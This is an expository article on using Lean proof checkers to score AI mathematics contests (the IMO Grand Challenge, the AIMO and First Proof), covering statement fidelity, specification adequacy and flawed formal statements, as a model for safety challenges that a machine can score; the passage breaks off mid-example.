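# Formal mathematics prizes as a model for safety challenges that a machine can score

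## What a proof checker decides and what it leaves to people

Some mathematics competitions for AI systems use a computer program to score entries. In the IMO Grand Challenge, a proof checker must accept the entrant's proofs of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize, a program compares final answers. No jury has to read the entries, so an organiser can score thousands of attempts cheaply and by the same standard. People who work on the safety of software and AI systems have reason to want the same arrangement, in which an entrant would submit a system with a proof that it never does some harmful thing, and a machine would check the proof. How well this would work depends on what a proof checker decides.

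A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. People or AI systems write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Automath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq, Metamath and Mizar alongside Lean, which is the most popular among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, dates from 2017, and human experts review what goes into it. Mathlib now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Anyone can cite a standard result from the library. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to buying a part off the shelf, since users need not understand a theorem's proof because Lean checks that the new argument applies the theorem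 correctly.

### One small theorem

The sum of two even integers is even. A tutorial from ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, uses this fact as its first example. One way to write it in Lean is:

```
import Mathlib

-- the statement
theorem even_plus_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  -- the proof
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hn
  use r + s
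  omega
```

The statement runs from `theorem` to `:=`. It begins with a name, `even_plus_even`, which is only a label. It then introduces two integers, m and n (ℤ is the set of integers), and two assumptions, `hm`, that m is even, and `hn`, that n is even. The conclusion, that m + n is even, comes after the colon.

The last four lines of code are the proof. They rely on Mathlib's definition of `Even`, which LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even* reproduces. Under this definition, a number a is even if there is some r with a = r + r. The first `obtain` line splits the assumption about m into an integer r and the fact that m = r + r. The next line does the same for n, with an integer s. The line `use r + s` then gives r + s as the number whose double is m + n. This leaves the equation m + n = (r + s) + (r + s), which `omega`, a routine for integer arithmetic, derives from m = r + r and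 n = s + s.

A formal statement includes every definition it uses, so this one includes the definitions of `Even`, the integers and addition as well as its two lines. Such definitions involve choices. Mathlib used to define an even number as one of the form 2 · c, and later changed this to r + r. The two versions agree for integers, but somebody had to see that they do.

An organiser can also replace the four proof lines with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The file then contains a precise problem and no solution, and an entrant has to replace the `sorry` with a proof.

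Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. It does not receive the four lines in the form above. Programmers use types to sort data into kinds, such as whole numbers or text. Lean also treats every statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type, as *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) explains. For the theorem above, the object takes two even numbers, with the evidence that they are even, and returns a pair made up of the number r + s and a derivation of the equation that r + s must satisfy. The proof lines are instructions, called tactics, that build this object piece by piece. The kernel then works out the object's type from the rules of the logic and compares it with the statement.

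The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, explains that bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactics build. Even experimental tactics are therefore safe to use. The kernel does not check style either. In the tutorial from ZIB, Lean's own search command finds a one-line proof of the even-number theorem that is much harder to read than the step-by-step version, and the kernel accepts both.

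### Why checking is easier than finding

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each entry Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and the implication Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The last entry is the theorem.

To check such a list, one confirms that each entry is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries. A clerk who understood none of the mathematics could do this, and the work grows only moderately with the length of the list. Finding a proof is much harder, because a great many axioms and earlier results could come next at every point, most of them lead nowhere, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every statement of ordinary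 logic, whether a proof exists. Lean's logic is richer than Hilbert's scheme, and a single step can require the kernel to carry out a long calculation, so a short proof is occasionally slow to check. In practice, checking a proof is still far easier than finding one.

Some figures give the scale. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labour according to Hales, who also puts it at about 500,000 lines. By contrast de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one of the newer kernels rechecks the whole of Mathlib, five times as many lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. (That is the time for the finished proof objects alone. Building the library from its source code means running all the tactics again, which takes far longer.)

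Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had produced in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he tried to compile it at home and ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He needed better hardware to compile the code, but he did not need to follow 13 million lines of argument.

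This gap allows a contest to take entries from anyone. Mathematicians can't verify every result they need, so they ordinarily rely on people they know and journals they trust, as Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes. A kernel makes the entrant's reputation irrelevant. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project, running from software down to chip design, in which no human reviewed any of the proofs. Trust in those proofs depends only on the kernel and the statement, not on which AI model wrote them or how well it explained its reasoning. This matters for AI entrants in particular, because a language model can write a false proof in English persuasive enough that a tired referee may let it pass, but fluency doesn't affect a type checker's result.

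The same software also gives the same result on every machine, as *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) observes, so an entrant can run the check before submitting and will usually know the score in advance. But a rejection is much less informative than an acceptance. It shows that this proof fails, perhaps because it lacks one trivial step, but the statement may still be true. Showing that the statement is false requires a proof of its negation.

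### What has to be right for an accepted proof to count

An accepted proof means something only if its trusted base is correct. This base consists of the logic, its axioms, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the hardware, and the definitions in the statement.

The axioms are easy to inspect. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* tells authors to check that the list contains nothing beyond three standard ones. Those three let a proof treat logically equivalent propositions as equal, pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and treat related objects as equal after grouping them into classes. A `sorry` anywhere in the proof or the results it relies on appears in the list as an extra axiom. The inspection is necessary because Lean lets users declare their own axioms, including false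 ones, and everything follows from a contradictory set of axioms.

Kernels are programs and can have bugs, which is one reason to use more than one. Lean's October 2026 release included four additional kernels, and a user can recheck a proof with all of them. According to de Moura, one of the four comes with a consistency proof, which shows that everything the kernel accepts holds in a model built from set theory, provided that set theory is itself consistent. Users therefore don't have to trust that this kernel's code is free of programming mistakes, but they still have to trust its compiler and runtime.

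A proof checker does not check whether a definition matches its intended meaning. If someone has defined `Even` wrongly, every kernel will correctly accept a proof that is valid under that definition.

### Three questions about an accepted proof

For anyone who has to award a prize, or rely on a guarantee, an accepted proof raises three separate questions:

- Does the proof establish the formal statement?
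- Does the formal statement match the informal claim? This is the question of statement fidelity.
- If the claim is true, is that what people wanted in the world? For a system built to a specification (a formal statement of what it must do or must never do), this is the question of specification adequacy.

A kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, assuming the trusted base is sound. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes the same limit. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and lists "high-reward proof competitions" among the cases that call for its strictest procedure, but even that procedure assumes that someone trustworthy has written the statement correctly.

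Statement fidelity can fail even when the text of the statement stays the same. Suppose the file with the even-number theorem contained its own definition, under which `Even a` means that there is some r with a = r. Every integer would then be even. The statement would read as before and the kernel would accept a proof, but the theorem would be trivial. Assumptions can cause a similar problem, because the kernel certifies only that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. If the original theorem also assumed that m is odd, Lean would accept a proof that m + n equals 7, since no integer is both even and odd.

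Buzzard gives a subtler example on Xena, a Lean definition named `FermatsLastTheorem` in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. It compiles and looks right, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless in a contest, because nobody can prove the statement and someone will eventually ask why. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is worse, because it leads to an accepted proof and possibly a payment.

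People have to check that a formal statement matches the intended claim. Mathlib's maintainers have done this for the library's statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. For anything else, the Lean community's guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm the match, and they warn that a statement named `TheRiemannHypothesis` may not actually state the Riemann hypothesis. The notes from MIT call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and make people responsible for it. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* argues that writing a claim in Lean helps, because every notion needs a precise meaning before the statement will compile. The person writing the statement therefore tends to notice confusions between notions that went unnoticed in prose.

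A formal statement can be faithful to the informal claim and still be an inadequate specification, because the claim itself may describe the wrong thing. Suppose the rule for a train is that its doors never open while it is moving. An engineer can formalize this rule without losing any meaning and prove that the control software obeys it. Software that never opens the doors at all would pass the same check, even though it could trap passengers in a fire. Whether this is a problem of adequacy or fidelity depends on how much the informal claim already contains. If the engineer's brief had been "safe doors", one could say the formal rule didn't match it. In either case, the kernel can't detect the problem because it only checks the proof against the formal statement.

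The question of adequacy hardly arises in pure mathematics. Once someone has proved a faithful statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem holds, whatever else happens in the world. Mathematicians do ask a related question, which is whether a result is interesting. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University points out in the Simons Foundation article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which interests nobody. The organiser of a prize settles this question beforehand by choosing the problems.

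A safety guarantee gets no such relief, since its whole use lies in how the system behaves once people depend on it. Carina Hong of Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, put the difficulty this way on the podcast Latent Space: "Humans are bad at specifying everything we want." (Her companion claim, that anything one can specify one can also prove, is too strong as it stands, since people can specify falsehoods as well.)

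A proof checker also leaves open whether the mathematical description of a system matches the system itself. In the chip project of *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, the Lean kernel covers the step from the specification to the design files that the project generates. Other tools have to check that later versions of the design still correspond to those files, because in August 2026 no general-purpose public program could translate hardware descriptions into Lean. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to prove theorems about rules for AI agents in security work. Lean validates the derivation, but applying the result to a deployed agent takes further assumptions, which the paper declares separately and Lean does not validate. Where a safety proof also rests on a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system will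 act, the kernel takes that description as a premise and cannot compare it with the environment.

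## Choosing what the machine will score: final answers, formal proofs or written proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants attempt three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each. Graders award up to seven points per problem, so a perfect score is 42. Many AI contests borrow the IMO's problems or its gold-medal standard, but depending on the contest, entrants may submit a number, a proof in Lean or a proof in ordinary prose. An organiser has to choose the format early, because it affects who can enter, what the marking costs and what a high score means.

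### Formal proofs: the IMO Grand Challenge

Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research helped found the IMO Grand Challenge in 2019. He told Quanta Magazine the following year that he considered IMO problems the hardest that clever people can learn to solve somewhat reliably.

The rules of the IMO Grand Challenge fit on one page. The format is called formal-to-formal because the AI receives each problem as a formal statement in Lean and must return a formal proof. Lean's kernel must be able to check the proof within 10 minutes, roughly the time a human judge spends on a student's solution. There is no partial credit. The AI gets the same four and a half hours per session as the students and can use any amount of hardware, but not the internet. Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the IMO, and other people must be able to run it easily. To win, the AI must earn enough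 points for a gold medal. The founders described these rules as a preliminary proposal and never followed it with a final version.

Lean was chosen to remove ambiguity about scoring. With Lean, the organiser also doesn't need to know a solution in advance, so the same format works for unsolved problems.

Under the rule against partial credit, every problem earns either seven points or none, so the total must be a multiple of seven. The gold-medal threshold in 2024 was 29. A student could reach it with four complete solutions and a single point for progress on a fifth problem, but a formal-to-formal entrant would have needed five complete solutions, or 35 points. The rule therefore raised the threshold for a machine by six points, nearly the value of a full problem.

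Lean also makes proofs longer. Axiom (2026), a company that builds an AI prover, describes an argument that looks obvious in prose but became a Lean file of 2,054 lines, which the company says it had not tried to shorten. The system took 518 minutes to generate the file, nearly twice the length of an IMO session. A time limit that is fair to a student writing prose may therefore be strict for a system writing Lean, however good its mathematical ideas are.

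Somebody also has to write the formal statements, and the Lean community has developed conventions for them. A contest that accepts written proofs avoids this work because entrants and graders can both use the original problem.

### Final answers: the AIMO progress prizes

The trading firm XTX Markets launched the AIMO Prize in November 2023 with a fund of $10 million. Half is a grand prize for the first AI model to perform at the level of an IMO gold medal in an approved competition. Most activity so far has been in the smaller progress prizes, which run on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Each uses 50 unpublished problems with whole-number answers, and a program compares the entrant's number with the correct one.

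Problems that don't naturally have such an answer need adjusting. In one AIMO problem, the length of a certain segment in a triangle is a fraction, so contestants must write it as m/n in lowest terms and submit m + n. Many IMO problems require only a proof, and these are harder to convert.

The AIMO Prize put $1.048 million into its first progress prize. The top five teams could share $253,952 if they met minimum scores, and the rest of the money would go to the first team that scored at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and the private leaderboard. Kaggle shows the public leaderboard during the contest and decides the final places with the private one, which is based on different problems. If no team reached 47 on both, the remaining money would roll over to the next contest. Winners had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

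Team Numina won the first AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize in July 2024, against a field of 1,161 teams, and received $131,072, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). Its score was 29. NemoSkills, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won the second Progress Prize with 34 correct answers. First place was worth $262,144. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the entry had five hours on four L4 graphics processors, which works out at six minutes per problem.

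The third contest, in 2026, attracted more than 4,000 teams. Wizwand's *AIMO*, a page of benchmark results, lists the best score as 46. This is consistent with *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, in which Nakago (2026), an entrant, reports that nobody reached 47 and so nobody won the largest award, worth about $1.5 million.

These scores reflect the contest's limits on hardware and openness as much as what AI could do at the time. OpenAI's o3-preview, a closed model, correctly answered 43, 46 and 47 of 50 problems from the second contest at three increasing levels of computing power. NemoSkills had won that contest with 34. An organiser who wants to know the state of the art would learn more from the o3-preview test, but a closed model's score is irrelevant to the AIMO Prize's purpose of encouraging models that anyone can use.

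#### What a correct answer shows

A program that compares only final answers can give full marks to an entrant whose argument is wrong. Suppose a problem asks how many regions are formed inside a circle by marking five points on it and joining every pair with a straight line. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, so an entrant may conclude that the number always doubles and submit 16. That answer is correct, but the doubling rule fails at six points, which give at most 31 regions, not 32.

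One remedy is to change the numbers in a problem and ask again. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, are building a contest around this idea. They take olympiad problems, including the one about the triangle, and for each write a short program that computes the answer from the problem's inputs, so they can generate any number of variants with known answers. They report that strong models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro, can systematically fail on such variants even when they solve the original problems.

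Entrants in their contest have to predict, from a model's behaviour and internal workings, whether it will still answer a problem correctly after such changes. In early tests on one small model, a classifier using the model's internal representations was right about 58% of the time, and one using signals of the model's confidence about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures have wide error margins. For now, asking more questions seems a better way to detect shortcuts than inspecting the model, though it doesn't show whether the model could write a valid argument.

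A model can reach a right answer with a wrong proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collects more than 5,000 AI-written proofs that people have graded, partly to find out how closely final-answer scores agree with proof scores. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent competitions, also warns that final-answer scores can mislead. Keeping problems secret, as AIMO does, prevents models from seeing them in training, but *MathArena* points out that it also prevents outsiders from reproducing the results.

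#### Guessing and luck

Nakago describes AIMO's problems as easy to guess and hard to verify. Most teams in the third contest had a model attempt each problem many times and then submitted the most common answer. This works only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gets the right number in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong number in 40%. A single attempt has a 30% chance of success, but the most common answer across a thousand attempts will almost certainly be the wrong number.

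According to Nakago, even openly available models could have reached 47 if a problem had counted as solved whenever any of 20 attempts was correct. The teams had difficulty picking out the correct attempt. A proof checker would have removed this difficulty for any attempt written as a Lean proof. In a contest scored on final answers, only the organiser has the answer key, so the score partly measures how well entrants can judge their own work.

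Luck also affects who wins. The third contest presented its problems one at a time in random order, and entrants had to decide how long to spend on each without seeing the rest. Some teams gambled on finishing hard problems quickly. Nakago estimates that if 200 teams gamble this way, about four will reach a score of 45, leaving a steadier approach with a higher average score almost no chance of winning. He suggests that future contests show all the problems at the start, and perhaps accept several answers to a problem, each with a stated confidence.

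The main advantage of answer matching is that it takes little computation. Four thousand teams with 50 answers each require 200,000 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost at once. But somebody has to know every answer beforehand. A safety guarantee for a new system has no such answer key, so comparing final answers is the AIMO method that carries over least to safety challenges.

### Written proofs and the people who grade them

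The IMO relies on human graders, called coordinators. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that they work from confidential marking schemes, hear from the national team leaders, and discuss solutions with one another and with the person in charge of the problem, so that similar work gets similar marks. In 2025 the coordinators had no such process for AI. Company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to assess their systems' solutions on the spot. A competent mathematician can judge a good deal about a proof in that setting, but the resulting mark isn't quite equivalent to one from the full procedure.

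Unlike a kernel, human graders can give credit for partial progress. They also read the original problem, so nobody has to check whether a formal statement matches it. But their judgement of a proof is fallible. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, described below, does not count the result for one later solution as an IMO score, because the independent mathematicians who graded it did not have access to the official marking scheme.

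Grading written proofs also takes a lot of time. If every team in the third AIMO contest had submitted six proofs, and a grader had spent 10 minutes on each, the grading would have taken 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

#### First Proof

The First Proof project applied this method to research mathematics. Its organisers collected problems from mathematicians' own work whose proofs were not yet public. They published the first batch of 10 in February 2026, gave everyone a week to work on them, and then released the solutions. They did not enforce rules or grade the entries.

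The results were hard to interpret. OpenAI ran an internal model on all 10 problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. People also chose some of the attempts that the company submitted. When a mathematician picks the best of several attempts, the result depends partly on their judgement, and a reader can't tell how much.

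For the second batch, the organisers ran a proper contest and tested only publicly available models. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that this limited the field to OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups. The organisers paid expert graders to meet at Harvard. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, called the grading "painful, thankless". The results came out on 10 June 2026, and Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

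First Proof could ask about areas of mathematics for which Lean may have few of the necessary definitions, and it could accept any system able to write prose. But it had to limit the number of entrants, because experts can grade answers to research problems from four entrants but not from four thousand.

#### Letting language models do the grading

An organiser might hope to save money by having language models grade the proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of model grading, because official IMO graders and the paper's model judges marked the same work.

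A system built at NVIDIA entered the 2026 IMO and worked entirely in prose, with no proof checker. Three versions of the company's Nemotron model began with 384 attempts at each problem. Two of the versions then acted as judges, each assessing every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if the judges found it complete and correct in all 16 assessments. Otherwise it used the judges' criticisms to revise the most promising proofs and tried again, for up to eight rounds. To choose what to submit, all three versions graded the finalists on the IMO's seven-point scale, 16 times each.

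By the end of the contest, the model judges' assessments implied a total of about 32 points. Moshkov and colleagues later consulted a separate jury of models, which arrived at about the same total. The official graders awarded 30, with full marks on four problems but only one point each on Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of model judges had given more credit.

The model judges' error of two points in 42 was small enough for tracking a system's progress during development, but too large for awarding a medal. The gold threshold was 29, so two points either way could decide the result. Moshkov and colleagues also conclude that the error reflects a blind spot the models share. If so, adding more such judges won't correct it.

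### What the olympiad results say about the formats

AI systems have now taken on the IMO's problems in both formal and written formats.

| Year | System | Form of the solutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Formal, from problems translated by hand | 28 of 42 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Written | 35 of 42 |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | Written | 35 of 42 |
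| 2025 | Harmonic's model | Lean | Five of six problems |
| 2026 | Nemotron system (NVIDIA) | Written | 30 of 42 |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | Written | 42 of 42 |
| 2026 | AxiomProver (Axiom) | Lean | 42 of 42 |

In 2024 the formal approach was ahead. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its two systems earned full marks on each of the four problems they solved, finishing one point short of gold. AlphaProof worked in Lean, while AlphaGeometry 2 used separate software for geometry. People had first translated the problems into formal language, so the result did not show whether the systems could have handled the text that students receive. The systems also had more time than the students. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced the result on a Lean discussion forum, where Kevin Buzzard asked whether one can claim a silver medal after taking three days over one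 of the problems. He added that the students would no doubt also have solved far more with three days.

A year later the best-known results came from systems that wrote prose. Google DeepMind entered officially, and IMO coordinators certified its score of 35. OpenAI was not an official participant. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records its researchers' statement that their model worked under the students' conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. The IMO had invited OpenAI to attempt a Lean version of the contest, but the company declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language, according to its researcher Noam Brown, whom Willison quotes. A rule requiring Lean would have excluded both of the year's 35-point results, and an organiser who relied on it would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

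Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that the start-up Harmonic published Lean proofs for five of the six problems. These are stronger evidence that particular proofs are correct than a mark from a panel of graders, but they were harder to compare as contest entries, because two entrants may prove slightly different statements of the same problem. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, published Lean versions of that year's problems and argued that if several teams reported formal-to-formal results without using a common version, they would deserve criticism for evading comparison.

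Correct proofs also don't show how the developers obtained them. The article in Scientific American warns about teams that generate many solutions and present only the best, which students can't do. A kernel checks only the proof it receives, not the discarded attempts, the time spent or any help from people, so an organiser who cares about these things must supervise the run.

The IMO improved its arrangements for AI in 2026. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit solutions to the IMO's organisers for assessment within a set period and without human intervention, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social media company, scored a perfect 42 with dots-note-3.0. The company said that no large language model had previously earned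 a perfect score under the official judging process, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its Celia system. Only seven of the 666 students earned a perfect score.

AxiomProver's perfect score, in Lean, came from outside this process. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to InternetUA, he reported on LinkedIn that all four scored 42.

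In 2026, systems that wrote Lean and systems that wrote prose could both solve all the IMO problems, so the choice between the two made much less difference at this level than it had the year before. IMO problems can also no longer rank the strongest systems. An organiser who wants to rank them needs harder problems, as First Proof has, or tighter limits on the entrants, as AIMO has.

### Has anyone met the Grand Challenge's rules?

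The question came up on the Lean forum as soon as Google DeepMind announced its 2025 result. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, pointed out that the model was proprietary and did not use Lean. Eric Wieser of Google DeepMind wrote that he didn't think anyone was claiming to have met the Grand Challenge's conditions. Another participant called the challenge "sort of dead" because AIMO, the prize that had attracted money, did not provide formal statements.

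Some participants wondered whether the committee might relax the rules. The IMO had already confirmed that the solutions deserved gold, so Lean was arguably no longer needed for independent verification. Thaman replied that one can't waive agreed criteria after the event. Buzzard, a member of the committee, wrote that he wanted to promote interactive theorem provers and open-source methods, and that the challenge had absolutely been meant to require both.

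The results of 2026 come closer, but each one still seems to lack something:

- AxiomProver produced Lean proofs for all six problems, but the rules also call for an open-source release before the first day of the IMO and a run within the time limit.
- NVIDIA has released its model's parameters, training data and code. Its system used no formal prover, though, and without partial credit its 30 points would have been 28, below the gold threshold.
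- RedNote promised after the contest to make dots-note-3.0 open source "in the near future", as Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports. The rules require the release to come first, and they require Lean.

Apparently nobody has met all the rules of the Grand Challenge, although AI passed the gold-medal standard in 2025. The challenge had three aims, mathematical ability, machine-checkable proofs and open software, and developers found they could pursue the first without the other two. An organiser who cares about all three has to give entrants a reason to accept the extra conditions. The Grand Challenge had no prize money, and the companies with the strongest models could get the same publicity from an ordinary gold medal.

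### Why AIMO turned to graded proofs

In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest that replaces 50 numerical answers with six IMO-style problems, whose solutions experts will grade. Entrants may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families of language models, whose developers publish their training data as well as the models.

The announcement gives no reason for the new format, but the original plan for the grand prize suggests a likely one. When AIMO launched in 2023, it asked for solutions that people could read and an expert panel could grade. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, noted that this differed from the Grand Challenge, since both the problems and the solutions would be informal. The grand prize requires performance equal to an IMO gold medal, and the IMO awards its medals for proofs, so correct final answers alone cannot show that a model has reached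 that standard. On this reading, answer matching was an easy way to measure progress while models were still far from the goal, but it could measure little further progress by the third contest, when the best score was one short of the 47 threshold.

The guessing and luck that Nakago describes may have been another reason. Grading proofs deals with guessing, because a correctly guessed number without an argument earns few points. It may do less about luck in general, because with six problems instead of 50, a single good or bad result has a much larger effect on the total. Having fewer problems does keep the grading affordable.

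The $5 million grand prize appears to be unclaimed. NVIDIA's system received a gold-level score from official graders, and its parameters are public, but the prize is only for models that reach this level in an AIMO-approved competition.

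## Writing the formal statement of each problem

A contest run on the IMO Grand Challenge's rules needs a Lean statement of every problem. The organiser usually starts from an English problem with a known solution. They must then choose a type for each variable, spell out conditions that are implicit in the English, and specify what an entrant must prove. Lean rejects syntax errors, but a statement can compile without matching the original problem.

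A mistake in the formal statement can make a problem harder or easier. If the organisers leave out an assumption, the theorem becomes more general and may be false. If they leave out part of the conclusion, there is less to prove. Contradictory assumptions make the problem trivial.

### Numbers that behave differently in Lean

Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, from Xena, amounts to this:

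```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

It fails only because ℕ includes 0, so adding the conditions `0 < x` and `0 < y` repairs it.

Other traps come from operations that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined, or whose results fall outside the type. Lean's functions have to return a value of the stated type for every input, so they return a default instead. Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, calls these defaults junk values. Lean accepts all three of these lines:

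```
example : (3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (1 : ℕ) / 2 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, division of natural numbers drops the remainder, and division by zero returns zero. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, but they can change what a statement means. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5. In the Lean version, both divisions are between natural numbers, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9. The statement that 5 is the smallest such n is therefore false.

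#### A false Goldbach

Truncated subtraction can also make a famous conjecture trivial. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 on is the sum of two primes. From 6 on, both primes have to be odd. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a statement that resembles this conjecture and got a proof of it through Lean. A version of the trick looks like this:

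```
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q - n = 0 := by
  exact ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

In ordinary arithmetic, p + q − n = 0 is equivalent to p + q = n. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 whenever n is at least p + q, so the equation means only that p + q ≤ n. The theorem therefore requires only two odd primes whose sum is *at most* n, and 3 and 3 satisfy it for every n from 6 on. For n = 20, Goldbach's conjecture requires a pair such as 7 and 13, but the proof can use 3 and 3 because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

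The theorem uses Lean's standard definitions of primes, addition and subtraction, and its proof adds no axioms. Karazoupis submitted it to Comparator Live, an online service for checking Lean proofs, and it passed all six of the service's kernel checks. In a separate test with exact integers on 999,998 even targets, the pair 3 and 3 had the right sum only for n = 6.

Writing `p + q = n`, or doing the subtraction in the integers, repairs the statement. The proof never uses the assumption `he` that n is even, and an unused assumption is a good reason to reread the statement. It doesn't prove that the statement is wrong, since competition problems sometimes include conditions that a solution doesn't need.

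The same trap can make a true claim false. One problem in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for t between 1 and 6 and asks when P equals 160. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But in natural-number subtraction 4 − 24 is 0, so P is 180 and the statement is unprovable.

Less obvious differences arise from Mathlib's more general definitions. At school, the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's power function for real numbers gives 1 for (−8)^(1/3), because its definition has to fit a wider theory that includes complex numbers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found a school-level problem about cube roots that was false in Lean for this reason, and formally proved the counterexample.

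### Missing and contradictory assumptions

Contestants in the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad had to prove that marking the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane produces at least 1,991 marked points. An early Lean version in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement was false until CombiBench's maintainers added the condition.

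A missing assumption can also be harmless. One linear algebra exercise asks for a proof that a linear map on a finite-dimensional space takes all its values on some subspace that meets the map's kernel only at zero. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who specialise in such errors, mistakenly describe the assumption as essential. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, guarantees such a subspace in any dimension, so the Lean statement is still true and is more general than the exercise.

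Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous to a contest. FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, includes one about a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms at the divisors of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides the nth term. With different names, and with a short proof added, the Lean version is:

```
theorem divisor_sum (f : ℕ → ℕ)
    (hf : ∀ k : ℕ, ∑ d ∈ k.divisors, f d = 2 ^ k) (n : ℕ) : n ∣ f n := by
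  have h := hf 0
  simp at h
```

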